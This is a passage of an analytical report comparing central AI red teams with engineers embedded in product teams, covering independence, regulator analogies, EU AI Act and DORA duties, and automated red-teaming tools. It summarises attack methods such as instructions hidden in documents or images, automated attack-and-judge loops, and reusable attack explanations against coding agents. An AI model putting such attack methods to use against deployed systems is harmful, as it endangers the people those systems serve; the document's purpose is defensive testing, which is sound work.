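A second tester may find faults that the first one missed, but this only helps if both are able to report what they find. For a red team, "independent" can mean at least four things:

- not having built the system
- not reporting to the manager responsible for it
- being free to report bad news
- being able to delay a release.

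A central team in its basic form didn't build the systems it tests and doesn't report to the people who manage them. It may still lack the freedom to report bad news or the power to delay a launch. Suppose the bank's central team discovers, a week before launch, that the chatbot will show one customer another customer's loan application. If the head of security answers to the executive who announced the launch date, the testers may be pressured to call the problem minor. Even if they report it honestly, the product's owner may accept the risk and launch on time.

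In the plain form of embedding, the engineer reports to the product team's manager and becomes less of an outsider over time. If the hospital's engineer writes a filter for referral letters and then retests the triage assistant, they are testing their own work. Microsoft's red team avoids this by leaving fixes to the product teams.

| | Central team, plain form | Embedded engineer, plain form |
| --- | --- | --- |
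| Did not build the system | Yes | Yes at first, less so after helping with designs and fixes |
| Does not report to its manager | Yes | No |
| Free to report bad news | Depends on the head of security | Depends on the product manager |
| Can delay a release | Only if the release rules say so | Only if the release rules say so |

Amazon's launch process gives its central reviewers the power to block a release. A company could give an embedded engineer the same power, although the engineer would find it awkward to use against their own manager.

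### What red teamers say about pressure

The most direct evidence comes from *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), an interview study of 17 people in China involved in red teaming generative AI. It describes "organisational resistance", in which a company avoids making changes that a serious finding would require. Eleven interviewees described red teaming that started only after the software had been built. By then, a flaw in the basic design is expensive to fix.

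One tester at an outsourcing firm recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another outsourced tester worked on weather-prediction software. The leaders at first liked his team's fabricated disaster reports and thought they might work as social media promotion. Then the team got into the underlying system and paused the sensors linked to the AI, and the defenders could not fix the weakness. The leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks.

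Both men were outside contractors, so they presumably had no part in building the systems and did not report to the product managers. They still came under pressure, which suggests a central team could too. Numbers and seniority may also matter. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side.

Ren and colleagues use the term "organisational inertia" for red teaming that finds little because the setting discourages a thorough search. One interviewee explained that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for bugs along the same lines, where the developers have already prepared defences. This is a plausible worry about embedded engineers, though the interviewee was a university researcher. In another case, a manager told testers not to bother with attacks already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed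 those. A central or an embedded team could be given this instruction, and it would rule out most retests.

The study recommends red teaming throughout development, partly because testers may then seem less disruptive. An embedded engineer is well placed to test this way. Being close to the team might therefore reduce resistance and increase inertia, but the study doesn't measure either effect.

The sample has several limits:

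- The researchers recruited through social networks and through referrals from people they had already interviewed.
- Five of the 17 were university researchers, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience of red teaming.
- The study covered only generative AI, so it says little about the bank's credit model.
- It did not compare central teams with embedded engineers, and it relied on the interviewees' own accounts.

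The interviews are good evidence that this kind of pressure exists, but they can't show how common it is or whether it is worse for central or embedded testers.

### An engineer who serves several products

In an ISACA article on dedicated security engineers, Oliver Kling argues for sharing them between products. He says a shared engineer feels less pressure to keep the project moving, because they take instructions from a department head or a central security chief, not the project leader. He also expects the engineer to have more power, be more objective and apply the same standards to every product. Kling offers no data, and he has a commercial interest in this arrangement because he leads a team of security engineers and penetration testers at a consultancy.

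Release pressure on engineers depends mainly on who gives them instructions, so an engineer with only one product could be relieved of it too. Serving several products may reduce the pressure a little further, since no single launch would dominate the engineer's year. Kling thinks five projects at once would probably be manageable, but 20 might not be.

Outside testers may be easier to ignore, but sitting with the developers doesn't guarantee their attention either. The developers whom Türpe and colleagues studied had fixed about 4% of the reported vulnerabilities before the consultants returned for a workshop. Tuladhar and colleagues' resident engineer also reported weaknesses without result, until he got the whole team to score the risks.

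Kling accepts that the project and budget owner makes the final decision on whether to apply a security measure. The engineer he describes can speak more freely than one who reports to the project leader, but still can't block a release.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Two US regulators, one for nuclear safety and one for banking, have placed inspectors on site for decades. These inspectors work for the government, so they are further removed from the organisations they examine than any company's own red team. If their independence still needs protection, an embedded engineer's probably does too.

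The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to rely on visiting inspectors from its regional offices. They spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants and the rest preparing, travelling and writing up their inspections, according to *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*, an early-1980s report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO). In 1978 the NRC began stationing inspectors at plants full-time.

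The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worried from the start that its inspectors would lose their objectivity. Its *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as working without bias, "free from both partiality and antagonism". Antagonism is also a concern for red teams, because a tester who has fallen out with the developers may exaggerate findings, and the developers may then stop believing the tester.

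The NRC's main safeguard has been a limit on how long an inspector can stay at one plant, which it has extended several times.

| Period | Maximum stay at one plant | Reason for the extension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1981 | 3 years | |
| From 1981 | 5 years | No problem with objectivity so far, and many plants now had at least two inspectors |
| 1997 to September 2025 | 7 years | |
| Since September 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty in filling the posts |

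The 1981 figures come from GAO, and the seven-year limit comes from the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025). *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records the Commission's decision to raise the limit to ten years. The current inspection manual (NRC, 2026) allows exceptions with senior approval.

There is little evidence of lost objectivity. GAO reported that the NRC had not found it to be a significant problem, although its ways of checking were limited. In one case, the NRC suspended an inspector for accepting free tickets from a utility employee, but he was a visiting inspector, not a resident. Canada had kept two resident inspectors at each plant for about 20 years without rotating them, and had identified no cases. Still, an inspector who has lost objectivity mostly leaves out findings, and such omissions are hard to notice.

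The drawbacks of moving people were easier to see. Residents said they needed one to two years to know a plant thoroughly. After a couple of years, some noticed that faults they had treated as isolated formed a pattern. When the NRC began reassigning regional inspectors to plants, annual turnover among reactor operations inspectors rose from 3.5% to 17%. GAO concluded that the NRC should encourage moves without requiring them. However, its interviewees weren't a random sample, and residents had a reason to argue against moving because they expected it to cost them an average of $7,700 each.

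If learning a plant takes one to two years, it takes up 20 to 40% of a five-year stay but only 10 to 20% of a ten-year one. An AI system should be much quicker to learn. If the bank's embedded engineers need six weeks to learn a system, as assumed, and work 44 weeks a year, moving them every two years would take up about 7% of their time. The bank could therefore probably rotate them far more often than the NRC does.

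The NRC also has cheaper safeguards, which a company could copy:

- Each resident spends at least one week a year inspecting another site.
- Managers record the inspector's objectivity in an annual review. They consider, for instance, whether the inspector independently checks what the plant's operator says.
- Plants with one or two reactors normally have two resident inspectors.

GAO described other measures that some regional offices used, including a new supervisor every three years and temporary postings of about two weeks. Most of the residents it interviewed liked the idea of temporary postings. One said that seeing other plants helped in judging how clean a plant should be. An embedded engineer at the bank would have similar difficulty judging what failure rate is unusual for a chatbot.

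These safeguards depend on having enough staff. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that the NRC's measure of residents' objectivity through diverse experience got a red rating for 2025. The agency attributes this to a government shutdown and expects the rating to recover. Its staff had supported the ten-year limit, arguing that existing safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity, so it matters whether those safeguards still work during disruptions such as a shutdown.

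### Examiners based inside banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, started placing examiners inside the largest ones in the 1990s to watch their management closely. Critics then said the banks would capture the examiners, according to American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks*. GAO defines regulatory capture as a regulator acting "in service of private interests" at the public's expense because of those interests' actions, according to CU Times' *OCC Lacks Policies to Avoid Regulatory Capture, GAO Says* (2019).

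An international peer review published by the OCC (2013) recommended moving the examiners out of the banks and into shared OCC offices. It also found advantages in letting specialists work on several banks for shorter periods, because specialist skills were scarce. This is similar to the staffing argument for a central red team.

The OCC agreed to rotate its large-bank examiners every five years in cities with several large banks. Its *Summary of Responses to Peer Review Recommendations* (2014) lists "broader, fresh perspectives" as a benefit. The OCC did not complete its plan to move examiners off site. American Banker's *New OCC head scraps plan to move big bank examiners off site* reports that Joseph Otting, a former banker, dropped the plan in his second week in charge because it was "not practical", and cited rotation as one of the existing protections. The OCC therefore reached much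 the same compromise as the NRC, in which inspectors work on site but don't stay at one site permanently.

GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), unlike the other two federal bank regulators, did not require the case managers of large banks to rotate. GAO recommended that the FDIC require rotation, and the FDIC disagreed. Banking Dive reports that GAO later repeated the recommendation in a letter to the FDIC's chair, warning that not rotating case managers "could compromise their independence". These warnings don't show that long-serving examiners are more lenient or that rotation makes them stricter.

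GAO's findings on what happens after an examiner spots a problem are more useful for comparing red teams. Supervisors, who had not built or managed the banks, identified many concerns at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank as early as 2018, but took no enforcement action that would have required the banks to address them. Both banks failed in 2023, at an estimated net cost of $3.2 billion to the deposit insurance fund.

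Pressure can also come from inside the examiners' own organisation. FDIC examiners at two banks told GAO they were concerned about managers changing conclusions without consulting them or being unreceptive to other views. GAO interviewed examiners for only three banks per regulator, so these concerns may not be typical. Similarly, the manager of a central red team who wants good relations with the product teams might tone down a report before it leaves the department.

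GAO recommended a formal process requiring managers to consult the examiners before changing a decision. The OCC already records disagreements between examiners and their supervisors. A company could easily do both. If the bank's head of security lowers a finding's rating, the report should keep the tester's original rating and the reason for the change.

### EU duties on high-risk AI systems

The EU AI Act places its main duties on testing a high-risk system on the provider, the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A bank that builds its own credit model is a provider. If the bank buys a hiring filter from a supplier, it is normally a deployer and has lighter duties.

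Three articles matter most for red teaming.

| Article | What the provider must do |
| --- | --- |
| 9, risk management | Look for foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test the system before release against measures and thresholds set in advance |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Make the system resilient to errors and to attackers, including those who tamper with its training data, craft inputs to mislead it or try to extract confidential information |
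| 17, quality management | Have written procedures for testing before, during and after development, say how often tests take place, and set out who is responsible |

These duties apply to the high-risk uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 as first planned.

None of the three articles mentions red teaming or requires the testers to be independent of the product team, so either a central team or embedded engineers could do the testing. For most Annex III uses, the provider also assesses its own compliance, though a triage assistant that counts as a medical device may need an outside assessment under other rules.

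The duties affect how each model would have to work. Risk management has to continue throughout the system's life, so a central team that visits once a year would need someone in the product team to manage risks between visits. An embedded engineer could do that easily, but the quality management procedures would have to cover weeks when the engineer is ill or the post is empty. Under both models, the provider needs records of what the testers did, which are harder to produce if much of the work is informal conversation with developers.

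### Financial firms under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It covers their computer systems in general, so an AI system can fall under both DORA and the AI Act. DORA is concerned with whether systems can withstand failures and attacks, so a test that meets its requirements could miss a credit model's unfair treatment of a group of applicants.

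Under Article 24, all but the smallest firms must test the systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year. The testers may be internal or external, but they must be independent. A firm that uses its own staff must give them sufficient resources and avoid conflicts of interest in designing and carrying out the test. Firms must also have procedures for fixing the problems found and for checking that the fixes are complete, which in practice means retesting.

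The bank's central team should be able to meet these conditions. An embedded engineer who reports to the product manager or tests their own fixes has an obvious conflict of interest. DORA does not forbid placing a tester in a product team, but the bank would have to explain how it keeps the tester independent. A simple solution would be for another system's engineer to carry out the yearly test.

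The rules are stricter for threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attackers against a firm's live systems. Authorities choose which firms must do these tests, and those firms must normally test at least every three years. Under Articles 26 and 27, internal testers need the authority's approval, and the firm must hire external testers for at least every third test. Banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly may use only external testers, so neither their central team nor their embedded engineers can do these tests.

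### The NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary and applies to AI systems of any kind. It recommends that regular assessments involve "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers for the system", independent assessors, or both. It also recommends consulting users, subject specialists and affected communities where necessary.

A central team clearly fits this description. An embedded engineer who only tests fits it too, because the framework excludes front-line developers and doesn't mention reporting lines. That is harder to argue once the engineer writes part of the product. The hospital's engineer could probably comment on designs and still respect the framework's intent, but someone else should assess the filter the engineer wrote.

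This recommendation deals mainly with one of the four parts of independence, that the testers did not build the system. An organisation could follow it and still have testers who are afraid to report a serious fault to their manager.

### Duties on general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has applied separate rules to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and serve as the basis for other products. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

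*Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, an article by the law firm CMS, explains that the providers of these models must conduct and document adversarial testing. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring red teaming by name. The documentation must describe internal or external testing, so a company can use its own staff. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers also expects independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

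These duties apply to companies such as OpenAI and Google. CMS suggests that a company could also become subject to them by offering the public a chatbot built on such a model, but this seems too broad. The bank would be the provider of the chatbot, which is a system, while the supplier would remain the provider of the model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. Connecting a model to the bank's documents uses far less than that.

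The bank still has its own duties even if the supplier has red-teamed the model. If the bank uses a general-purpose model to decide who gets a loan, the result is a high-risk system, and the bank has to test how it behaves in that role.

CMS also points out a legal reason why a company might not want faults recorded in writing. Someone who sues over harm from an AI tool may ask for the red team's records, and evidence that the company knew about a fault could help to show that the product was defective under EU product liability law. Lawyer-client confidentiality might protect some reports, depending on why the company ordered the test, but CMS warns that this is not guaranteed. The pressure to keep faults out of writing affects both central and embedded testers. Liability risk is a poor reason to avoid testing, though, because failing to look for faults can break the AI Act where testing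 is compulsory.

### Which set-ups satisfy each text?

The table gives a reasonable reading of the texts, but regulators and courts may interpret some of them differently, especially DORA's requirement of independence.

| Text | Who may test | Central team | Embedded engineer, plain form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
| DORA, yearly tests | Independent internal or external testers | Yes, if it has no conflicts of interest | Doubtful |
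| DORA, threat-led tests | External testers only for the most significant banks; elsewhere, approved internal testers for some tests | Some tests at some firms | Very unlikely |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | People who were not front-line developers, independent assessors, or both | Yes | Yes, if the engineer doesn't build the product |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Internal or external testers | Yes | Yes |

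None of the laws or standards in the table requires a central team or an embedded engineer. Using an embedded engineer as a tester needs the most care at a bank, because DORA is the only one of these laws that requires independent testers for ordinary tests. The hospital has more freedom, as long as its tests are thorough and continue after release.

A company can also meet the minimum requirements without making its system safe. An engineer at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in AI safety, because regulators would be unlikely to single it out. Some testers in the same study worked mainly from lists of banned words. A team that works this way might satisfy an inspector without ever testing the system with the hidden sentence in a referral letter.

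The texts also leave open who can stop a launch. The AI Act prohibits providers from releasing high-risk systems that fail its requirements, but it does not give the red team a veto. If the bank wants its testers to have the power to delay the chatbot, it has to write that into its own release rules and specify who can overrule the testers.

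## How do automated testing tools change the comparison?

Software can now do much of the attacking and scoring in a red-team operation. This mainly reduces the number of staff a central team needs, and it lets product teams repeat old attacks with little effort. People still have to decide what to look for and check the results.

In most of the tools, one program writes a test input, the target system responds, and a second program, called the judge, scores the response. The first program can use the score to write a better input, and the loop repeats until an attack succeeds or the tool reaches a limit. In *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), each finding comes with a severity rating, a suggested remedy and the exact exchange that demonstrated the weakness.

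At the hospital, an attacking program could write 500 versions of a referral letter, and the judge could check whether each one moves a patient with chest pain down the queue. That is easy to score because the answer is yes or no. It is much harder to score whether the assistant gave the patient dangerous advice, and a tool would normally leave that to a language model.

### From PyRIT to RAMPART

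Microsoft first built automated tools for its central red team and later adapted them for developers. Its 2021 tool, Counterfit, tested conventional machine-learning models but didn't suit generative AI, so the company built PyRIT. When it released PyRIT publicly, Microsoft (2024) said that its red team used automation for routine tasks and to find risky areas that needed more attention, but that automation was not a replacement for manual probing.

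ITPro's *Microsoft wants customers to start red teaming generative AI systems* lists five parts of PyRIT: targets, datasets, a scoring engine, attack strategies and a memory. Users have to write code and know which attacks suit the target. Microsoft then launched the AI Red Teaming Agent, which runs PyRIT's attacks for developers who build on Microsoft's AI platform (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes a further step, in which engineers turn red-team findings into tests that run whenever the code changes.

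| Tool | Mainly for | Takes in | Gives out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyRIT | Security researchers | A target, starting prompts, attack strategies and a scoring method | Scored responses |
| AI Red Teaming Agent | Developers | A model or application, kinds of risk and attack strategies | An attack success rate and a scorecard |
| RAMPART | Engineers building an AI agent | A scenario, a connection to the agent and a definition of safe behaviour | A pass or a fail |

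A developer on Microsoft's community site scanned one application with three language models behind it. The attack success rates were 0%, 2% and 12.5%. The model that scored 0% had a content filter in front of it, which caught many of the attacks, so the scan measured the whole set-up and not just the model.

An AI agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so RAMPART can run the same test many times. In Microsoft's example, an engineer might require safe behaviour in at least 80% of runs. That would be far too lenient for the hospital, since a system would usually pass even if an attack delayed one urgent patient in ten. A stricter rule needs more runs. If an attack works 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 20 runs will all look safe, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once.

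### Do automated attacks beat human ones?

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) studied 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a site where users try to make language-model systems reveal secrets or break rules. The paper compared how often users eventually solved a challenge.

| Approach | Challenges solved |
| --- | --- |
| Manual only | 47.6% |
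| Automated only | 76.9% |
| Both | 63.1% |

Users chose their own methods, so the results don't show that people get in the way of automation. Someone who can write an attack script is probably a better tester to begin with, and some of those who used both manual and automated methods may have started automating only after getting stuck. The researchers also work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and develops automated red-teaming tools.

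Persistence is a more convincing advantage of automated tools. One automated session succeeded on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. Manual successes took a median of 1.5 minutes, against 11.6 for automated ones, but this may partly be because few people would write a script for a problem they can solve by hand in two minutes.

A group of people can still do better than an automated tool. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), at least one person succeeded in each of 29 scenarios. The best individual who tried them all succeeded in 75%, and an automated search succeeded in 69%. The individual's result is more relevant to an embedded engineer, who works alone, and the search came fairly close to it.

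Combining human and machine ideas seems to help a little. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) reports success rates on one language model of 75% with attacks that people had devised, 78% with attacks that its own agent had devised, and 82% with both. (Its text gives 86% for the combination.)

### What current agents can do

AI agents have improved quickly at this work. In mid-2025, the best model tested in *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) solved 43 of 70 AI red-teaming challenges. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), an agent planned and ran a whole exercise. The operator described the task in ordinary language and wrote no code. In about three hours, the agent ran 674 attacks, aimed at 68 harmful goals, on Meta's language model Llama Scout.

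The headline success rate is 85%, but only 401 of the 674 attacks (59.5%) fully succeeded. The 85% seems to count all 573 findings the agent reported, including 152 low-severity results that appear to be refusals. Dheekonda and colleagues, who also work for Dreadnode, say the tool reduces weeks of work to hours. No expert tested the same model for comparison, so that claim rests on the company's own experience.

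The best cost figures come from tests of ordinary computer networks, so they are only a rough guide for AI systems. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The team's own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, and nine of its 11 findings were valid. Some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but ARTEMIS submitted more false findings than the professionals did. The professionals found 49 different weaknesses between them, most of which were each found by only one or two people. A single cheap agent would therefore be a poor substitute for several testers with different habits.

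Newer models did well in *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), a test on a practice network that is vulnerable by design. Confirmed findings cost $2.68 to $3.63 each when the models ran inside purpose-built software. Without that software, the newest model found 18 weaknesses instead of 31, at $8.26 each. The study gives an illustrative estimate that a junior tester would charge $1,200 to $2,400 for the same coverage. Real networks have fewer easy weaknesses, and a human tester also explains the findings and advises on fixes.

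### Less work in each operation

A central team can turn this saving into a smaller staff. Suppose automation cuts the testing in each of the bank's operations from five weeks to three, or even to one. A visiting tester still needs a week to get to know the system. With the staffing formulas from earlier, the eight systems would need these numbers of people:

| Testing per operation | Central testers | Embedded engineers | Share of central operation time spent on relearning |
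| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 weeks | 5 | 8 | 17% |
| 3 weeks | 3 | 8 | 25% |
| 1 week | 2 | 8 | 50% |

The embedded engineers would have more time for design reviews and fixes, which would help somewhat, but the bank couldn't employ fewer of them without sharing them between systems.

The bank has reasons not to cut the central team to two people. One resignation would halve the team, and two people are unlikely to understand chatbots, scoring models and conventional security equally well. If the bank kept all five testers and testing took one week per operation, they could run 88 operations a year, which is 11 per system instead of three.

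By contrast, the last column of the table favours embedded teams. As automated tools reduce the effort of attacking a system, central testers spend a larger share of their time learning how it works, so the embedded engineer's knowledge of the system becomes a larger advantage.

Automation may reduce that advantage too. Microsoft released RAMPART together with Clarity, a tool that prompts developers with questions about a design before they build it and uses several AI programs to look for ways the design could fail. This is part of what an embedded engineer does at a design review. Microsoft gives no figures on how many design faults Clarity catches.

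### Retests between visits

Retests that take little effort help to cover the versions that a central team misses between visits. If the testers save their successful attacks as RAMPART tests, the product team can repeat them on every release. Siva Kumar told IT Brew by email that red teamers can also use RAMPART to vary their simulated attacks, which helps to catch fixes that block only the original wording.

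Existing automated tests cover only attacks that someone has already thought of. If a hospital's AI assistant starts booking appointments, the old tests won't check whether an outsider can fill a clinic's calendar. Microsoft recommends adding a safety test in the same code change as a new tool or data source, but someone in the product team still has to work out what to test.

With RAMPART, engineers write the tests, run them and treat failures like any other bug. This makes fixes more routine, but it also lets a team under pressure lower the pass mark or switch off a test, as developers in Tuladhar and colleagues' study did with their security scanner. For high-risk systems, someone outside the product team should probably approve changes to the pass mark.

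### Borrowed attack knowledge

Automated testing tools make up for some of the attack knowledge that a lone embedded engineer lacks. For example, an engineer who has never thought of hiding an instruction in an image can run a tool that already includes that attack. A tool is less useful if its attacks don't suit the system.

In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to make stored attacks easier to reuse. Their agent recorded why each attack worked, what condition it depended on and what evidence would disprove the explanation. If a stored attack later fails, testers can use this record to check whether the weakness is gone or the attack only needs new wording.

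The researchers tested attacks based on stored explanations on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each running three models. With one try at each new task, these attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best rival method. Explanations from one model kept an average of 88% of their success when used on another. Explanations moved between Claude Code and Codex had success rates six to nine percentage points lower than those found on the same agent.

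Those losses are much smaller than in the replay experiments described earlier, where most attacks failed after a change of software. An explanation seems to transfer better than an exact wording because the attacker can adapt it. But testing the system itself still worked better. Coding agents also resemble each other more than a bank's chatbot resembles its credit model, so explanations may transfer less well between the bank's systems.

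If all eight engineers rely on the same tool, they will all miss any attack it leaves out, so the bank would still need people who look for new attacks.

### Can the judge be trusted?

Language-model judges make mistakes. Microsoft's red team noticed that they are weak on medical content, which is a serious problem for the hospital. A judge can also make different errors on different systems. In an example from *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a judge that is right 80% of the time gives success rates of 46% and 60% for two systems whose true rate is 50%.

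False alarms become a problem when real failures are rare. Suppose the hospital runs 10,000 tests and the assistant fails dangerously in 1% of them. If the judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, it will flag 90 real failures and 495 safe responses, and miss 10 failures. A clinician will need almost 20 hours to check all the flagged responses at two minutes each.

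The number of tries also affects the score. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. If the hospital counts a weakness as present after any success, it has to use the same number of tries before and after a fix. Otherwise, the fix may look better or worse than it is.

### Harms that nobody asked for

Automated tools mostly find the kinds of harm that people tell them to look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had one model make 22,500 attacks on five language models, using 45 versions of its instructions. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds that an attack succeeded by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31).

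The details of the instructions also mattered. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The instructions came from five templates that also differed in other ways, so the examples may not account for the whole gap. Still, a low success rate could mean either that the system is safe or that the instructions were poor.

This is a good argument for involving people who know the system. The hospital's engineer might think of the confused patient who books three appointments, a case that a tool told to look for harmful language would never report.

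### More findings than a team can fix

Dheekonda and colleagues' agent rated 232 of its findings critical after three hours' work, about four times the number of weaknesses that the developers in Türpe and colleagues' study struggled to deal with. If the hospital's developers received that many critical findings in an afternoon, they might well ignore most of them.

Many of the 232 probably overlap, because the agent attacked each goal about ten times on average. Someone has to group them by cause before the developers start fixing them. Mao and colleagues did this with their attacks on coding agents and designed one fix for each family of weaknesses. Together the fixes reduced the attacks' success rate on one set of tasks by 41 percentage points, but about a third of the attacks still worked. Automated attacks are of little use if the product team has no time to fix the weaknesses they reveal.

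### Does automation favour one model?

On staffing alone, automation favours the central team. It also weakens the case for embedding an engineer whose main job is to repeat known attacks, because developers can increasingly do that themselves. The case for embedding is stronger where someone has to follow a changing system, write sensible instructions for the tools and get the problems they find fixed. The hospital's triage assistant needs all of this work, while a hiring filter that changes twice a year may need very little.

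The larger effect of automated tools is to change which testing is done centrally and which is done in product teams. Product teams can run known attacks routinely, even without an embedded engineer, and specialists can spend more time on new attacks and doubtful scores. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that automation could also limit how testers develop their skills. A bank that automates its routine attacks should therefore still have new testers do some by hand, or it may later have nobody who can tell when the software is wrong.

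## How are the two models combined, and how can an organisation choose?

An organisation can use different arrangements for different systems. A mixed model divides testing between a central team and people in the product teams, and can do so in at least four ways.

| Mixed model | Who tests | Whom they report to | Most likely failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split by risk | A central team tests the riskiest systems, and product teams test the rest | Central testers to the head of security, the others to product managers | A dangerous system gets a low rating |
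| Embedded engineers with a central head | One engineer in each product team | Head of security | The engineer gets conflicting demands |
| Central team with champions | Central testers, with champions running routine checks | Central testers to the head of security, champions to their usual managers | Champions have no time |
| Alternating engineers | Engineers who take turns in a product team and the central team | Head of security throughout | System knowledge disappears at each handover |

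Nobody seems to have compared these four. The evidence comes from companies' own accounts, mostly about conventional software, so the last column is partly judgement.

### Splitting the work by risk

Microsoft works this way. Its product teams test with tools and guidance from expert red teamers. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), product teams now get simplified instructions for a baseline assessment, with further steps for riskier systems. More than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on threat modelling for AI agents.

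Assigning testers by risk rating saves scarce testers for the systems that need them most, but it relies heavily on the ratings. Meta's reviews of privacy and content risks illustrate the danger of relying on product teams' own assessments. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) describes a process in which a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system. Human review used to be the default, but now the product team mostly decides whether to ask for it. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Meta says it automates only low-risk decisions and audits them.

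Those reviews aren't red-team operations, but a product team that rates the risk of its own AI system has a similar reason to rate it low, since a high rating may delay the launch. To catch this, the central team can test a few low-rated systems at random, but a small sample can easily miss the dangerous ones. If three of 30 low-rated systems are dangerous and the central team tests five of the 30, it has only a 43% chance of picking at least one of the three.

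Product teams may also test too narrowly, like the testers in Ren and colleagues' study who worked from lists of words. Better tools from the central team would help only if product teams used them. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) found that central teams often supply toolkits without requiring anyone to use them, and that people are more likely to use resources built into the platforms they already work with. The bank could therefore build its standard attacks into the software developers use to release new versions.

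Testers in a product team still report to its manager. Microsoft has updated its whistleblower process to cover concerns about AI, which at least gives its testers another way to report a problem.

### Embedding engineers under a central head

GitLab, which makes software for developers, organises part of its security work this way. Its job advertisement *Director, Product Security Architecture* describes a director who manages security architects, each dedicated to a major product area. GitLab's *Application Security Engineer* describes engineers who review code and help product teams with threat modelling and fixes. They work as "Stable Counterparts", the company's term for people from another department who keep working with the same team. These jobs are in conventional software security, so they provide little evidence of how well the arrangement would work for AI red teaming.

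When an embedded engineer reports to a central head of security, the product manager no longer directly controls the engineer's pay, but the organisation needs as many engineers as it would with plain embedding. Some of the pressure on the engineer can also return if the head, who may rarely see the engineer at work, asks the product manager for an opinion at the yearly appraisal. It would be better to judge the work by having another system's engineer repeat a few of the tests.

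The central head can also make demands that compete with the product team's. If the bank's head of security calls all eight engineers away for a month to deal with an emergency, all eight systems lose their tester. The head and the product managers should agree in advance on how much of an engineer's time the central department can take.

### Supporting a central team with champions

Microsoft has had responsible AI champions in its product groups since 2020. They give colleagues day-to-day help applying the company's AI rules. Division Leads run the programme in each part of the business, and corporate vice presidents are accountable for their groups and sit on a company-wide council. Microsoft doesn't describe the champions as testers, so a company that copied this network would still have to decide who does the red teaming.

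Champions can still be very useful to a rotating red team. At the bank, a champion would know when the chatbot had gained access to loan applications and could ask the testers to come back. The champion could also repeat saved attacks between visits.

The model can reach many teams at fairly low cost. Commonwealth Bank of Australia has 1,200 security champions, according to iTnews' *CBA looks to GenAI to assist 1200 'security champions'*. It trains them in the risks of their own roles and wanted to avoid relying too heavily on a central security team.

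A security leader quoted by tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that engineers are expensive and hard to hire, so they should concentrate on what they are good at, and that nobody should be responsible for an area outside their expertise. ISACA also doubts that training and central advice are enough, because there is always a more important deadline. These objections are convincing if a champion has to judge whether a triage assistant is safe, but much less so if the champion only has to report changes and rerun old tests.

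### How 10x Banking moved towards its product teams

10x Banking's *Embedding product security at scale* describes how a company can move from one arrangement to another as it grows. The company, which makes software for banks, sets out four phases:

1. Work out what security the business needs.
2. Hire people to provide it centrally.
3. Move some of the responsibility into engineering teams.
4. Possibly add full-time security specialists to critical teams.

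10x says a central security team, like a central infrastructure team, can become a bottleneck and leave people unsure who owns what. It therefore required every engineering team to nominate a security champion, although small teams can share one. Champions attend a bootcamp on threat modelling, application security and detecting attacks, then get one day every two weeks for security work, which doesn't have to be fixing weaknesses.

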